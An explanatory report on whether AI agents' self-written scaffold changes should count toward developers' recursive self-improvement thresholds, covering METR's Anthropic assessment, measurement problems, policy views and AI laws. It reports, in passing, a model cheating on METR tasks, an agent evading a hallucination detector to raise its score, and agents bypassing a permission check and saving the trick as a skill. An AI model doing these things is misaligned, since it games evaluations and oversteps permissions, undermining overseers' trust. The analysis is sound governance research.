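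The usual headline measures are too imprecise to reveal such a gain. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated on some attempts. Without those attempts, METR had no data for several informative long tasks. It estimated the model's time horizon at 71 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The top of that range is almost 900 times the bottom, so a new scaffold could double the horizon without a detectable change in the estimate. METR did not consider the number robust. It relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement.

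### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studies the pace of AI R&D across a whole company. METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

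The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main benchmark analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analyzing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
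| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment, using other evidence too | about 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

Adding unreleased models changed the estimate, which had been about 1.7, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz thinks someone looking only at public models could still argue that there was a single jump and that the pace otherwise stayed the same. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR had the unreleased models' benchmark scores but neither asked for nor received access to the models themselves.

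The 95 percent interval also understates the uncertainty, because it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models. An unusually slow period before late 2025 would make the later pace look faster than it was. Not everyone on the METR team agreed on the figure of two. The benchmarks also cover well-specified tasks, which may be a poor guide to open-ended research.

METR guesses that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, but it thinks factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025. In interviews, one researcher said they used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they tried far more of them with AI's help, but another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

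Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public. It redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers speed up. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and information about bottlenecks.

### Better scaffolds or better models?

METR's public account doesn't separate the effect of better scaffolds from that of better models. It also gives no figures for the separate stages of model training. According to the METR passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the data METR received covered pretraining, reinforcement learning, compute, benchmark scores and forecasts. The redacted material may include a breakdown by scaffold, but that list doesn't mention one.

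Scaffolds could have affected the result in two ways. Researchers work through agents, so a better scaffold speeds up their work. A benchmark score also measures a model running in a particular scaffold, so the index could have risen because Anthropic tested its later models with better scaffolds. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI added about 0.7 of the old pace (0.9 × 0.8). Scaffolds could account for anywhere from hardly any to most of that 0.7.

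A company that keeps its old models and scaffolds could measure the scaffold's contribution by testing every combination of the two. Suppose the old model solves 50 of 100 research tasks in the old scaffold. A new scaffold alone raises the result to 60, a new model alone raises it to 65, and the two together raise it to 85. The new scaffold therefore adds 10 tasks with the old model and 20 with the new one. Both numbers are correct, and they differ because the new model makes better use of the scaffold. The company could report the average, 15, but averaging is only one convention for splitting the credit between model and scaffold.

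Economists of AI progress have the same difficulty with computing power. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, starts from a model in which

software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Research compute here means the computing power researchers use to test ideas, as distinct from the power used to train a finished model. If AI makes researchers more productive, Anthropic has a strong reason to give them more research compute. Tadepalli calculates that allowing for this extra compute lowers AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. For example, if labor and compute grow by the same factor, labor accounts for 55 percent of the growth in this formula, and 55 percent of METR's 80 percent is 44 percent.

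But Anthropic would have had less use for the extra compute without AI to write the experiments, so one could also credit AI with part of what the compute achieved. It is similarly hard to separate a good scaffold's contribution. If the scaffold lets an agent run ten experiments overnight, removing the scaffold, the model or the processors would eliminate most of the benefit.

The formula also suggests why researchers can become much more productive while the company's overall progress speeds up only modestly. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling overall progress without extra compute requires software progress to go two to three times as fast. If labor and compute matter equally, labor must then become four to nine times as productive, because software progress rises with the square root of labor productivity. She raises this to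 perhaps ten times to allow for ideas getting harder to find. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about 12 times, which METR treated as very loose evidence. By the same formula, a scaffold that made every researcher 20 percent more productive would speed up software progress by about 10 percent (√1.2 ≈ 1.095), and overall progress by less. METR's method could not detect a change of that size.

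### How Anthropic judged its own threshold

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's weaker models posed very little risk of a catastrophe through automated research. METR reviewed that argument in May and agreed with the conclusion, but found the evidence inadequate. Much of its criticism concerned a survey of Anthropic's staff, which had a small sample and questions that were too coarse. Earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

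METR was willing to accept the conclusion partly because nobody had publicly reported the model automating any key field since its release. This lack of reports is also indirect evidence about scaffolds, because users will have tried the model in many that Anthropic never tested, though it doesn't cover scaffolds that people or agents build later. The survey is less useful here because staff who say that an agent saves them time are describing the model and scaffold together, and few could say how much each contributes.

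By August, Anthropic's public report described its research as significantly faster because of AI, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic was less confident in that judgment than before because its most concrete task tests had begun to saturate. METR seems to have had similar trouble with public models, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also describe these capabilities as increasingly hard to measure. Saturated tests are especially likely to miss scaffold gains, which are often small.

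Anthropic was less certain in the private version of its August report, according to Brinsa. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought the true value was more likely lower than higher, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

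In early November, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but was not part of the assessment, concluded from the published report that Anthropic had already crossed it. Within days, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. None of these judgments required working out how much scaffolds had contributed, but the estimate was so close to the threshold that even a small contribution could have determined whether Anthropic met it.

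### Indirect measures

Developers and outside researchers also track AI's role in research with narrower measures. Most of these would reflect a gain from the scaffold, but few could show that the scaffold caused it.

OpenAI measures recursive self-improvement with an index based on its own research work. According to The Decoder, the tasks include debugging research systems, speeding up the low-level programs that run on graphics processors, running machine-learning experiments and improving another model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 16.2 points higher on the index than GPT-5.5. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) nevertheless concluded that no GPT-5.6 model reached OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement.

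An agent needs tools for work like this, so a better scaffold would probably raise its score. But the published results rank models, so they would show a gain from the scaffold only if OpenAI reran the same model in the new one and published both scores. If OpenAI used different scaffolds for the two models, part of the 16.2-point difference may come from the scaffold.

Another approach is to track the share of research that AI leads. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027. A scaffold that let Claude complete a project from start to finish would raise that share with no change to the weights. A better model or a decision by managers to delegate more would also raise it, so evaluators can't tell from the share alone which change was responsible.

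The difference matters for forecasts like Todd's. If much of the rise in Claude's share came from fixing scaffold faults that had held the model back, it could slow once engineers had fixed the obvious ones. If the rise came from better models, further increases would depend more on the next training run.

Counts of code have a similar weakness. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, and adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that the increase still implies more than a twofold speed-up for Anthropic's researchers from coding agents alone. He assumes that the quality and wordiness of the code haven't changed, and some of his colleagues disagree with him. Anthropic's chart marks the launch of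 Claude Code, which is a scaffold, among its model releases, and the count includes whatever the scaffold and the models produced together.

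## Should scaffold changes count toward the thresholds?

Nobody proposes that a developer should halt its work whenever an agent saves a file. The disagreement is over what a developer should measure when it judges whether it has reached a threshold, and what should prompt it to measure again. There are four main answers:

- Measure the whole agent, including everything it has built for itself.
- Leave scaffold changes out, because they are ordinary engineering.
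- Count only effects, such as faster AI progress, whatever caused them.
- Treat a scaffold change as a reason to test again, not as a threshold crossed.

### Measuring the whole agent

The harm an agent can do depends on both its weights and its scaffold. If an agent that can replace a research engineer is dangerous, it is equally dangerous whether it gained that ability through training or through tools it wrote. A threshold that excluded scaffold changes would also be easy to avoid, because a company close to it could delay its next model and let its agents keep improving their scaffolds.

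The Institute for Security and Technology, a US nonprofit, comes close to this view in *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*. It defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system improving its own "architecture, training process, or underlying code" and then using the improved version to make further improvements. The institute expects this to happen through tooling and orchestration as well as through better models. But it hasn't proposed a threshold. Its August 2026 announcement, *IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement*, acknowledges that there are no agreed signals for when self-improvement should lead to closer monitoring or a pause.

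One argument for this view is that scaffold techniques spread easily. A better way of planning or handling tools takes little computing power to develop, whereas better weights usually require an expensive training run. It is also easy to copy and works on models people have already downloaded. If poor scaffolds have been limiting those models, a single published technique could make every copy more capable at once.

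Oddly, on this view it no longer matters who wrote the scaffold, so a tool written by the company's engineers counts as much as one the agent wrote. It is also unclear what counts as part of "the whole agent". An agent with 500 processors can do more research than the same agent with five, so a developer would have to specify a computing budget as well as a scaffold.

### Leaving out ordinary engineering

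Software teams fix parsers and write scripts every day, and nobody treats this as a safety event. According to Hebbar and colleagues, agents' scaffold edits are mostly "software-engineering hygiene" of the same kind, such as parsing and retries, and rarely add expert reasoning.

Schmid describes how Cline, which makes a coding agent, raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on Terminal-Bench from 47 to 57 percent by hand. A few months later, an agent applied the same method to another model, Kimi K3, for 17 hours and about $50 of computing, and raised the number of tasks solved from 69 to 79 out of 89, a gain of about 11 points. It is hard to see why the agent's gain should count toward a safety threshold if Cline's counts as product development. Schmid calls the agent's gain "bounded self-improvement" because nobody showed that the agent had become better at finding its next improvement.

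Gradient Flow's *Self-Improvement Without the Science Fiction* describes an experiment in which an agent raised its score by learning to avoid a hallucination detector rather than by hallucinating less. The newsletter calls this "ordinary metric gaming with a faster optimizer" and recommends standard remedies, including protected tests and easy rollback. Another newsletter, Turing Post, reserves the word "recursive" for cases where one generation of AI systems helps create the next with less and less human involvement.

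Counting scaffold changes could also produce constant false alarms. If a company's 1,000 agents each save ten notes a day, they make 10,000 lasting changes, nearly all trivial. Even Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, who want auditors to watch scaffolds, acknowledge that their criterion "errs toward false alarms", because an agent that keeps extending its reach may still level off.

These writers supply the parts of the argument that thresholds should ignore scaffold changes, but no one is known to advocate the full position. Anyone who did would have to say which changes are routine. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Krystal Jackson, who leads the institute's work on the subject, asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards.

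The kind of edit is a poor guide to whether it should count. Retry logic may seem minor, but it could allow a thousand research agents to work overnight unattended. Developers also can't always separate edits that help with tasks from edits to the improver. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, the same agent solves the tasks and proposes edits to the scaffold it runs in, so every edit changes how the improver works, though not necessarily for the better.

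### Counting only the effects

Self-improvement has a threshold mainly because it could speed up the growth of AI capabilities. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warns that automated research could make dangerous capabilities grow so fast that governments recognize new threats, such as cyberattacks, too late to prepare for them. This danger is the same whether the agent changed its scaffold or another part of itself.

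Anthropic's threshold of a doubled pace of AI progress is the clearest example of this approach. It avoids most arguments about definitions, and 10,000 saved notes won't trigger it unless they speed up research. METR estimated the pace at Anthropic without first deciding what is a scaffold and what is a model.

Some arguments about definitions remain, though. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, writes that METR's findings sharpen the question of what counts as AI-driven self-improvement. Applying Anthropic's threshold still requires separating AI's contribution from that of new staff and extra computing power, and METR could estimate AI's share only tentatively.

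### Testing again

A safety test result describes the system that was tested. If that system has since rewritten its tools, the result may be out of date even if the new version is harmless. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, the main proponents of this view, would monitor "whether the scaffold is expanding itself, not only whether the weights changed", but they don't propose a specific rule for when to test again.

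Some researchers reach a similar position from concerns about safety, not capability. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that constraints verified for one version of an improver or evaluator may fail after it changes. In *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) compare two coding agents that find the same way around a permission check. The first uses it once and keeps nothing. The second saves it as a reusable skill, earns a high score and uses it again, and a model later trained on that agent's work may learn the same trick. Only the second has become a different system that needs a new test. Gong and colleagues would judge a change by how long its effects last, how much of the system the agent can modify, and how much of the process runs without people.

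One developer's safety framework once called for re-tests that didn't depend on training. *Silent Revision* (2026), which compares successive versions of developers' frameworks, quotes the rule that models should have periodic reviews or be "assessed whenever major performance improvements are made". The developer later replaced this rule with an assessment before launch and evaluations afterward.

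Testing again doesn't fully answer the question, however. If the new test shows that an agent has reached the threshold because of tools it wrote itself, the developer must still decide whether that result counts. A re-test rule therefore has to be combined with one of the other answers.

### Four cases

The table applies each answer to the same four cases.

| Case | Measure the whole agent | Leave scaffold changes out | Count only effects | Test again |
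|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent adds a note to its memory file | Counts, but adds almost nothing | Doesn't count | No measurable effect | No test, if the rule exempts small changes |
| A university evolves a scaffold around a frozen public model | Counts, if anyone measures it | Doesn't count | No effect until a large developer adopts it | A test, but it is unclear who should run it |
| A laboratory's agents rewrite their orchestration and double the experiments they run | Counts at the next measurement | Doesn't count | Counts toward the total, probably late | A test soon after the change |
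| A private user lets an open-weights agent edit itself for months | Counts in principle, but nobody measures it | Doesn't count | Probably no effect on AI progress | Nobody has a duty to test |

Under all four answers, **the memory note** triggers no response. That is sensible unless the note makes the agent less safe, like the saved trick in Gong and colleagues' example or the saved coding lessons in Shao and colleagues' experiment. A threshold for research ability would miss such a note however the developer counted scaffold changes. A re-test would find it only if the rule covered small changes and the test included safety.

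What the agent changes may therefore matter more than how much it changes. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) rates the typical risk of changes to memory as low to moderate, to prompts and routing as moderate to high, to weights as high, and to the improver as high to very high. Some scaffold changes would then be at least as risky as retraining. The ranking comes from a design proposal, not an experiment, but it fits the cases better than a single rule for all scaffold changes.

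**The university.** One person can already do this kind of work, since an independent researcher built the agent in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses*. Not counting it toward the thresholds seems reasonable if the result is a published paper and a modest gain. But other people can then use the scaffold with the same model, a combination the model's developer never tested. The effects view works poorly here because no effect shows up until a large developer adopts the technique. The re-test view is hard to apply because the university may lack trained evaluators and the model's developer may not know the scaffold exists.

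The answers differ most in the laboratory case, which is also where excluding scaffold changes works worst. The agents have changed how fast the company can do AI research, but their work would not count toward the thresholds until it contributed to a new model.

An effects threshold might not register the change either. If running twice as many experiments is worth twice the research labor, with no extra computing power, Tadepalli's formula implies that software progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55 ≈ 1.46. In Anthropic's own example, software efficiency provides half of overall progress and computing power for training provides the rest. Overall progress would therefore be about

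0.5 + 0.5 × 1.46 ≈ 1.23

times as fast. If the laboratory doubled its research compute as well, software progress would double and the overall pace would be 0.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5 times the old one. Both figures are well below a factor of two. The rewrite would cross Anthropic's threshold only at a company that other uses of AI had already brought close to it.

That may be the right result, since doubling the number of experiments doesn't necessarily double the number of discoveries. But the developer should want to know about the change straight away, and of the four answers, only testing again would let it find out soon.

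None of the answers works well for a private user who downloads a model. Safety frameworks apply to the companies that publish them, so this user has no duty to measure anything. The UK AI Security Institute warns that open-weight models can let harmful capabilities spread "rapidly and irreversibly", and that people can remove the models' safeguards quickly and cheaply.

After months of editing themselves, most such agents would probably just be better personal assistants. If one became good at hacking, the cybersecurity threshold would be the relevant one. The best time to deal with this case is before the developer releases the weights, when it can still test what the model might do in a scaffold that improves itself.

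### Do effects appear too late?

An effects threshold may be triggered only after the acceleration it was meant to prevent. METR's review of Anthropic's August report supports this objection. METR agreed that the models of July 15 posed little catastrophic risk, but its judgment that they had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold came only on November 5, 113 days later. A company moving at twice the usual speed would make more than seven months of ordinary progress in that time.

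The delay could become more harmful. As Lorica notes, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's research from accelerating further over the next year.

The usual reply is that a developer can count effects it expects as well as effects it has seen, as Anthropic did when it declared its threshold met. Google DeepMind has moved in the other direction. *Silent Revision* shows that the company's lower threshold for AI research once covered a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development substantially. The later version covers only a model that "has been used" this way, so the threshold isn't met until the acceleration has happened.

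Considering expected effects partly answers the objection, but forecasting them requires early evidence. A scaffold that doubles the number of experiments is such evidence, so a developer that counts only effects still has good reason to track how its agents change their scaffolds.

### Does the model's ceiling make scaffold changes safe?

Even if the weights limit what an agent can do, nobody has shown that the limit is below the dangerous level, so testing the model well doesn't justify ignoring the scaffold.

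*From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops*, a July 2026 survey by Chen, Wang and Qu of 1,250 papers, gives a more formal version of the argument. It describes a proof that, under certain assumptions, a system can't reach a higher class of computation just by revising itself a finite number of times. To do that, the system would need something like reliable access to an outside source of answers.

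The proof is little reassurance about AI research. Its classes are defined by what a system can compute given unlimited time. Human researchers train better models with ordinary computers, so an agent could become much better at the same work without leaving its class. Chen, Wang and Qu also stress that none of the known limits "bounds the impact of bounded self-improvement plus human direction", and that combination is close to how AI companies work now.

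In the laboratory case, the ceiling also lasts only until the next model. A scaffold change that lets agents run more experiments may help the company train that model sooner, and the new weights can raise the ceiling on later scaffold changes.

The ceiling is least reliable for the private user, whose agent may have access to its own weights, because Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues exclude agents that can retrain themselves from their argument for it. They point to a different limit for such agents. In SEAL, the system whose model writes its own training material, performance on earlier tasks declined as updates accumulated. An agent that retrained itself for months might therefore lose old skills as it gained new ones.

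### Would a rule burden small developers for nothing?

An obvious objection to counting scaffold changes is that testing them could be expensive for small developers, and private users could ignore the rule. No one is known to have raised this objection in the debate over scaffolds. The agent that improved Kimi K3's scaffold used about $50 of computing, but a thorough comparison of four scaffolds would cost about $40,000. A small developer could therefore pay 800 times as much for the test as for the change. A private user who ignored the rule would pay nothing and go undetected.

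Thresholds in the current safety frameworks don't create this burden, because the frameworks apply only to the companies that wrote them. OpenAI could count its own agents' scaffold changes without requiring anything of a university. The objection becomes serious if lawmakers apply such a threshold to everyone.

It would then be largely right. The thresholds address the danger of faster AI progress, and a small developer with a public model has neither the processors nor the private research code to cause much of it. Its techniques may still matter once large developers adopt them, which is a reason for those developers to test their models with new public scaffolds, but not for every inventor of a scaffold to run a safety evaluation.

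### The facts in dispute

Part of the disagreement is about how much a faster research agent speeds up research. Chen, Wang and Qu describe estimates by Whitfill and Wu, who used data on four AI developers from 2014 to 2024. In one version of Whitfill and Wu's model, research labor can replace computing power, so better agents could speed up progress without more processors, and the laboratory's new scaffold would matter a great deal. In another version, which accounts for the size of the largest training runs, research needs both labor and computing power, so a shortage of processors would soon limit how much the agents could speed up progress.

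People also disagree about whether a scaffold can supply research judgment. Salvaggio doubts it. He argues that recursive improvement needs varied input, but a company's agents are copies with the same training and tend to converge on the same ideas. He cites a study from the summer of 2026 in which agents worked on research questions from unpublished papers and the papers' human authors graded the results. The agents handled the engineering but chose poor hypotheses and didn't abandon failed approaches.

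Stronger models have come out since then, and the laboratory case doesn't depend on the agents' judgment. If people choose the questions, agents that only run the experiments can still speed up the work. Salvaggio's argument is therefore stronger against a fully automated loop than against counting agents' contribution to a company's pace.

Another open question is how long scaffolds will matter. Weng finds it hard to forecast how much recursive self-improvement will rely on them, though she expects people will still need to specify goals and context. She thinks models may absorb many of today's scaffold improvements. If they do, tests of the model alone will show most of what an agent can do, and the case for a separate rule on scaffolds will weaken.

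The complaint about false alarms depends on how often a scaffold change matters, which nobody knows. Suppose one change in 10,000 would lead to serious harm that a $40,000 test would prevent. Testing every change would then cost $400 million for each harm prevented. That would be absurd for changes to saved notes, but could be reasonable for changes to the code that directs a laboratory's research, if the harm is a catastrophe. People who fear a catastrophe will accept more false alarms than people who expect a faulty product, even if they agree on the odds.

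Better evidence could settle much of this, but few researchers are collecting it. Only 60 of the 1,250 papers in Chen, Wang and Qu's survey are about theory, limits or safety. They found no established method for showing that a training loop is not improving itself past a threshold. A developer would need to prove this if regulators asked it to slow down.

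## What rules could govern scaffold changes?

As of December 2026, none of the main laws on advanced AI has a rule written for scaffold changes. The EU, California and New York decide which models to regulate mainly by how much computing power was used to train them. But once a law covers a model, the developer has general duties, some of which could apply to a new scaffold.

### Thresholds based on training compute

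According to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations*, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations carries "systemic risk", which brings extra safety duties. California's threshold is 10²⁶.

A scaffold search comes nowhere near either number. Running a language model takes roughly two operations per parameter for every token. Suppose the model uses 100 billion parameters for each token, and a search makes 4,800 attempts of about 2 million tokens each, or roughly 10 billion tokens in all. The total is

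2 × 10¹¹ × 10¹⁰ = 2 × 10²¹ operations

That is one five-thousandth of the EU threshold and one fifty-thousandth of California's. The operations probably wouldn't count toward either threshold anyway, because the search involves no training.

Training compute is still a sensible way to choose which companies to regulate. A developer can calculate it before anyone tests the model, and an agent that could speed up a leading laboratory's research probably runs on a model that already exceeds the compute threshold. But training compute is a poor trigger for retesting, because it stays the same however much the scaffold improves.

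### The EU's rules

The EU also uses compute to decide who is responsible for a modified model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider, with a provider's duties, only if the modification takes more than one-third of the original training compute. Under this rule, a company could build a far more capable agent on another developer's model without becoming responsible for that model.

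The underlying legal test is broader. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes it as a "significant change" in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which the Commission assesses case by case. Using a third of the compute only creates a presumption that the change is significant. One could argue that a scaffold that greatly increases a model's capabilities meets the broader test, but the FAQ's wording leaves little room for that argument, and a scaffold does not modify the model itself.

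The one-third rule doesn't apply to the original developer. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that anything the developer does to the model after the main training run is part of the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model. Regulators therefore have no new model to examine, but the developer's duties toward the existing one continue.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which accompanies the Act, is the closest thing in force to a rule on scaffolds. Signing it is voluntary, and developers that sign can use it to show that they meet the Act's safety duties. The Code tells testers to match the scaffolding and tools they expect a model's users to have. It also requires a developer to update its Model Report, which justifies the model's release, when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification has been materially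 undermined. The Code's examples include changes in capability from further post-training, additional tools or more inference compute.

An agent's self-written tools are additional tools, so a large gain from them should lead to an updated report even if nobody retrains the model. But the developer decides what is material. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, similarly says the Code's risk assessment is due before a new release or "ahead of a significant update". A developer that considers each small edit separately may never find a significant one.

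The Act also has a gap for internal systems, because its recitals exclude models that a company uses purely for internal processes, as long as those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. It is less clear whether this exclusion covers the many research agents that run on models the company also sells, since the model is on the market but the scaffold isn't.

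### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but a scaffold edit adds almost nothing to it. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million have the most extensive duties.

A developer must publish a transparency report before deploying a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The law doesn't define a substantial modification, but it requires each large developer to explain in its safety framework how it identifies one. A new scaffold therefore counts if the company's own criteria include it.

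SB 53 is stronger than the EU Act on internal use. Large developers must describe how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, and send summaries of their risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. But the law defines catastrophic risk by harm, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from specified causes. Those causes include a model evading its developer's control but not speeding up AI research, so a company might not have to report that its agents had doubled the number of experiments they ran.

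New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Legislators amended it in 2026 to follow California's law closely, including the 10²⁶ threshold, so a new scaffold raises much the same question there.

A developer could address several of these laws in one document. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws on both the EU Code and SB 53, has a section on updating model reports. A developer could use such a section to state publicly which scaffold changes require a new assessment, and outsiders could then hold it to that commitment.

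### Bans proposed in Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, but it has not become law. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece against the bill, points out that the bill uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it. The bill instead lists six "precursor" characteristics that could lead to superintelligence, and forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of them.

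Two of the six capacities could apply to a scaffold. One is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. The other is a system's capacity to modify its own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Neither depends on whether the weights change. Read literally, the clause on self-modification would cover an agent that adds a note to its own prompt, and the ban on possession would apply to a student who ran one of the published experiments.

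The sponsors don't seem to want a ban that broad, since Casar has said the bill wouldn't pause all AI systems. But they have also said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". If so, as Reason argues, the bill would outlaw AI that leading laboratories already use. A court or the new Department of Artificial Intelligence would have to decide how much self-modification the bill allows, and violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

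The bill's definition of superintelligence also includes a system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" the banned capabilities, according to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. A model could therefore be illegal because of a scaffold that nobody has written yet, if writing one would be easy. Evaluators would have great trouble proving whether it would be.

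Representative Ro Khanna has planned a narrower ban. His Human Control Over AI Act would ban recursive self-improvement and forbid a model to alter its main goals, its containment or its shutdown controls. Both bans would last until federal safeguards exist and a new agency gives its approval. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) reports this from CNBC's account of a summary of the bill. The second ban is useful because it selects changes by what they affect. It would let an agent improve its file editor but not alter its shutdown controls. The ban on recursive self-improvement would be harder to apply to scaffolds, because a company could fairly reply that hardly any system has met the test for it.

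Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone. It would need a definition that the longer bill lacks.

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), sponsored by Senator Josh Hawley, would have the Department of Energy run a program to evaluate advanced AI. It defines advanced systems by training compute, again with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so a new scaffold wouldn't bring a model trained with less compute into the program.

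### A five-level scheme

Some writers would regulate the improvement loop itself. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who doubts that an intelligence explosion is close, calls a fully closed loop a more important and tractable target for regulation than compute thresholds or superintelligence. He argues that people can stay in control without checking every task if the overall process has enough points where they can intervene, but a closed loop could remove those points.

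A July 2026 column in China's Economic Observer turns a similar idea into a set of rules. *当AI开始自己造自己* ("When AI begins to build itself", 2026), as republished by Huxiu, criticizes OpenAI and Anthropic for basing their proposals on a model's capabilities and catastrophic risks without breaking the loop into parts. It proposes five levels.

| Level | What the AI does | What the rules require |
|---|---|---|
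| 1 | Gives ordinary help with research and development | Nothing extra |
| 2 | Optimizes automatically toward a fixed goal | Isolation and saved logs |
| 3 | Forms its own hypotheses and modifies structures | Limits on resources and permissions; outside testing |
| 4 | Does most of the research and development | A special license and continuous auditing |
| 5 | Improves itself fully recursively | No unsupervised development; the strictest safeguards and joint international evaluation for every experiment |

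The levels depend on what the AI does in the loop, so they cover scaffolds without a separate rule. They also avoid the false alarms of a general ban, since a coding agent that tunes its own tools against a fixed benchmark would only have to run in isolation and keep logs.

But the boundary between levels 2 and 3 is hard to draw. Hyperagents works toward a fixed score, which suggests level 2, but it also rewrites the agent that proposes its edits, which suggests level 3. The column treats Hyperagents as weak recursion because people supply the test environment and nobody retrains the underlying model. A regulator would need to choose a level, because only level 3 requires outside testing.

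The column adds four "gates" that limit what an AI may modify, control its access to important resources, stop any single system from running every stage of the loop, and require human approval for all major changes. It also calls for tamper-proof logs, prompt reporting of problems, real access for outside evaluators, named people who are responsible, and liability insurance that rises with the level.

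### When to test again

A simple rule would require a new safety test whenever an agent's measured performance rises by a set amount. No known proposal gives a specific number for scaffold changes. The EU Code comes close by having developers run lighter tests at trigger points they define themselves, based on, for example, elapsed time, training compute or the tools available to the model.

The choice of baseline matters more than the size of the rise that triggers a new test. Suppose a rule requires a new safety test after a rise of 5 points. An agent scores 60 percent at its safety test and then makes ten changes to its scaffold, each worth 2 points. If the rise is measured from the last tested version, the third change triggers a new test. If each version is compared only with the one before it, the agent can reach 80 percent without triggering one.

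| Change | Score (%) | Rise since the last version | Rise since the last safety test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 64 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 66 | 2 | 6: new test |
| 4 | 68 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 70 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 | 72 | 2 | 6: new test |

If the developer compares each version with the one before, the rise is always 2 points, so the agent reaches 80 percent after ten changes without the rule ever requiring a test. If the developer compares each version with the last one that had a safety test, the third, sixth and ninth changes each trigger a new test. The agent is then more than 4 points above its last tested version only while the next test is being run.

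Random variation could trigger the rule when the agent has not improved. If the developer measures each version on a different random set of 60 tasks, an unchanged agent that solves 60 percent on average has about a 30 percent chance of appearing to gain at least 5 points. With 1,470 tasks per version, the chance falls to about 0.3 percent. At a dollar per attempt, running that many tasks would cost about $1,500 a night, or roughly half a million dollars a year. A large AI company could easily afford that, and it could run the full safety test only on nights when the score had risen.

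The rule would also stop working near the top of the benchmark, since an agent that already scores 97 percent can't gain 5 points. The developer would have to switch to harder tasks or use a different trigger for high scores, such as a halving of the failure rate. The developer should also measure the rise on held-out tasks.

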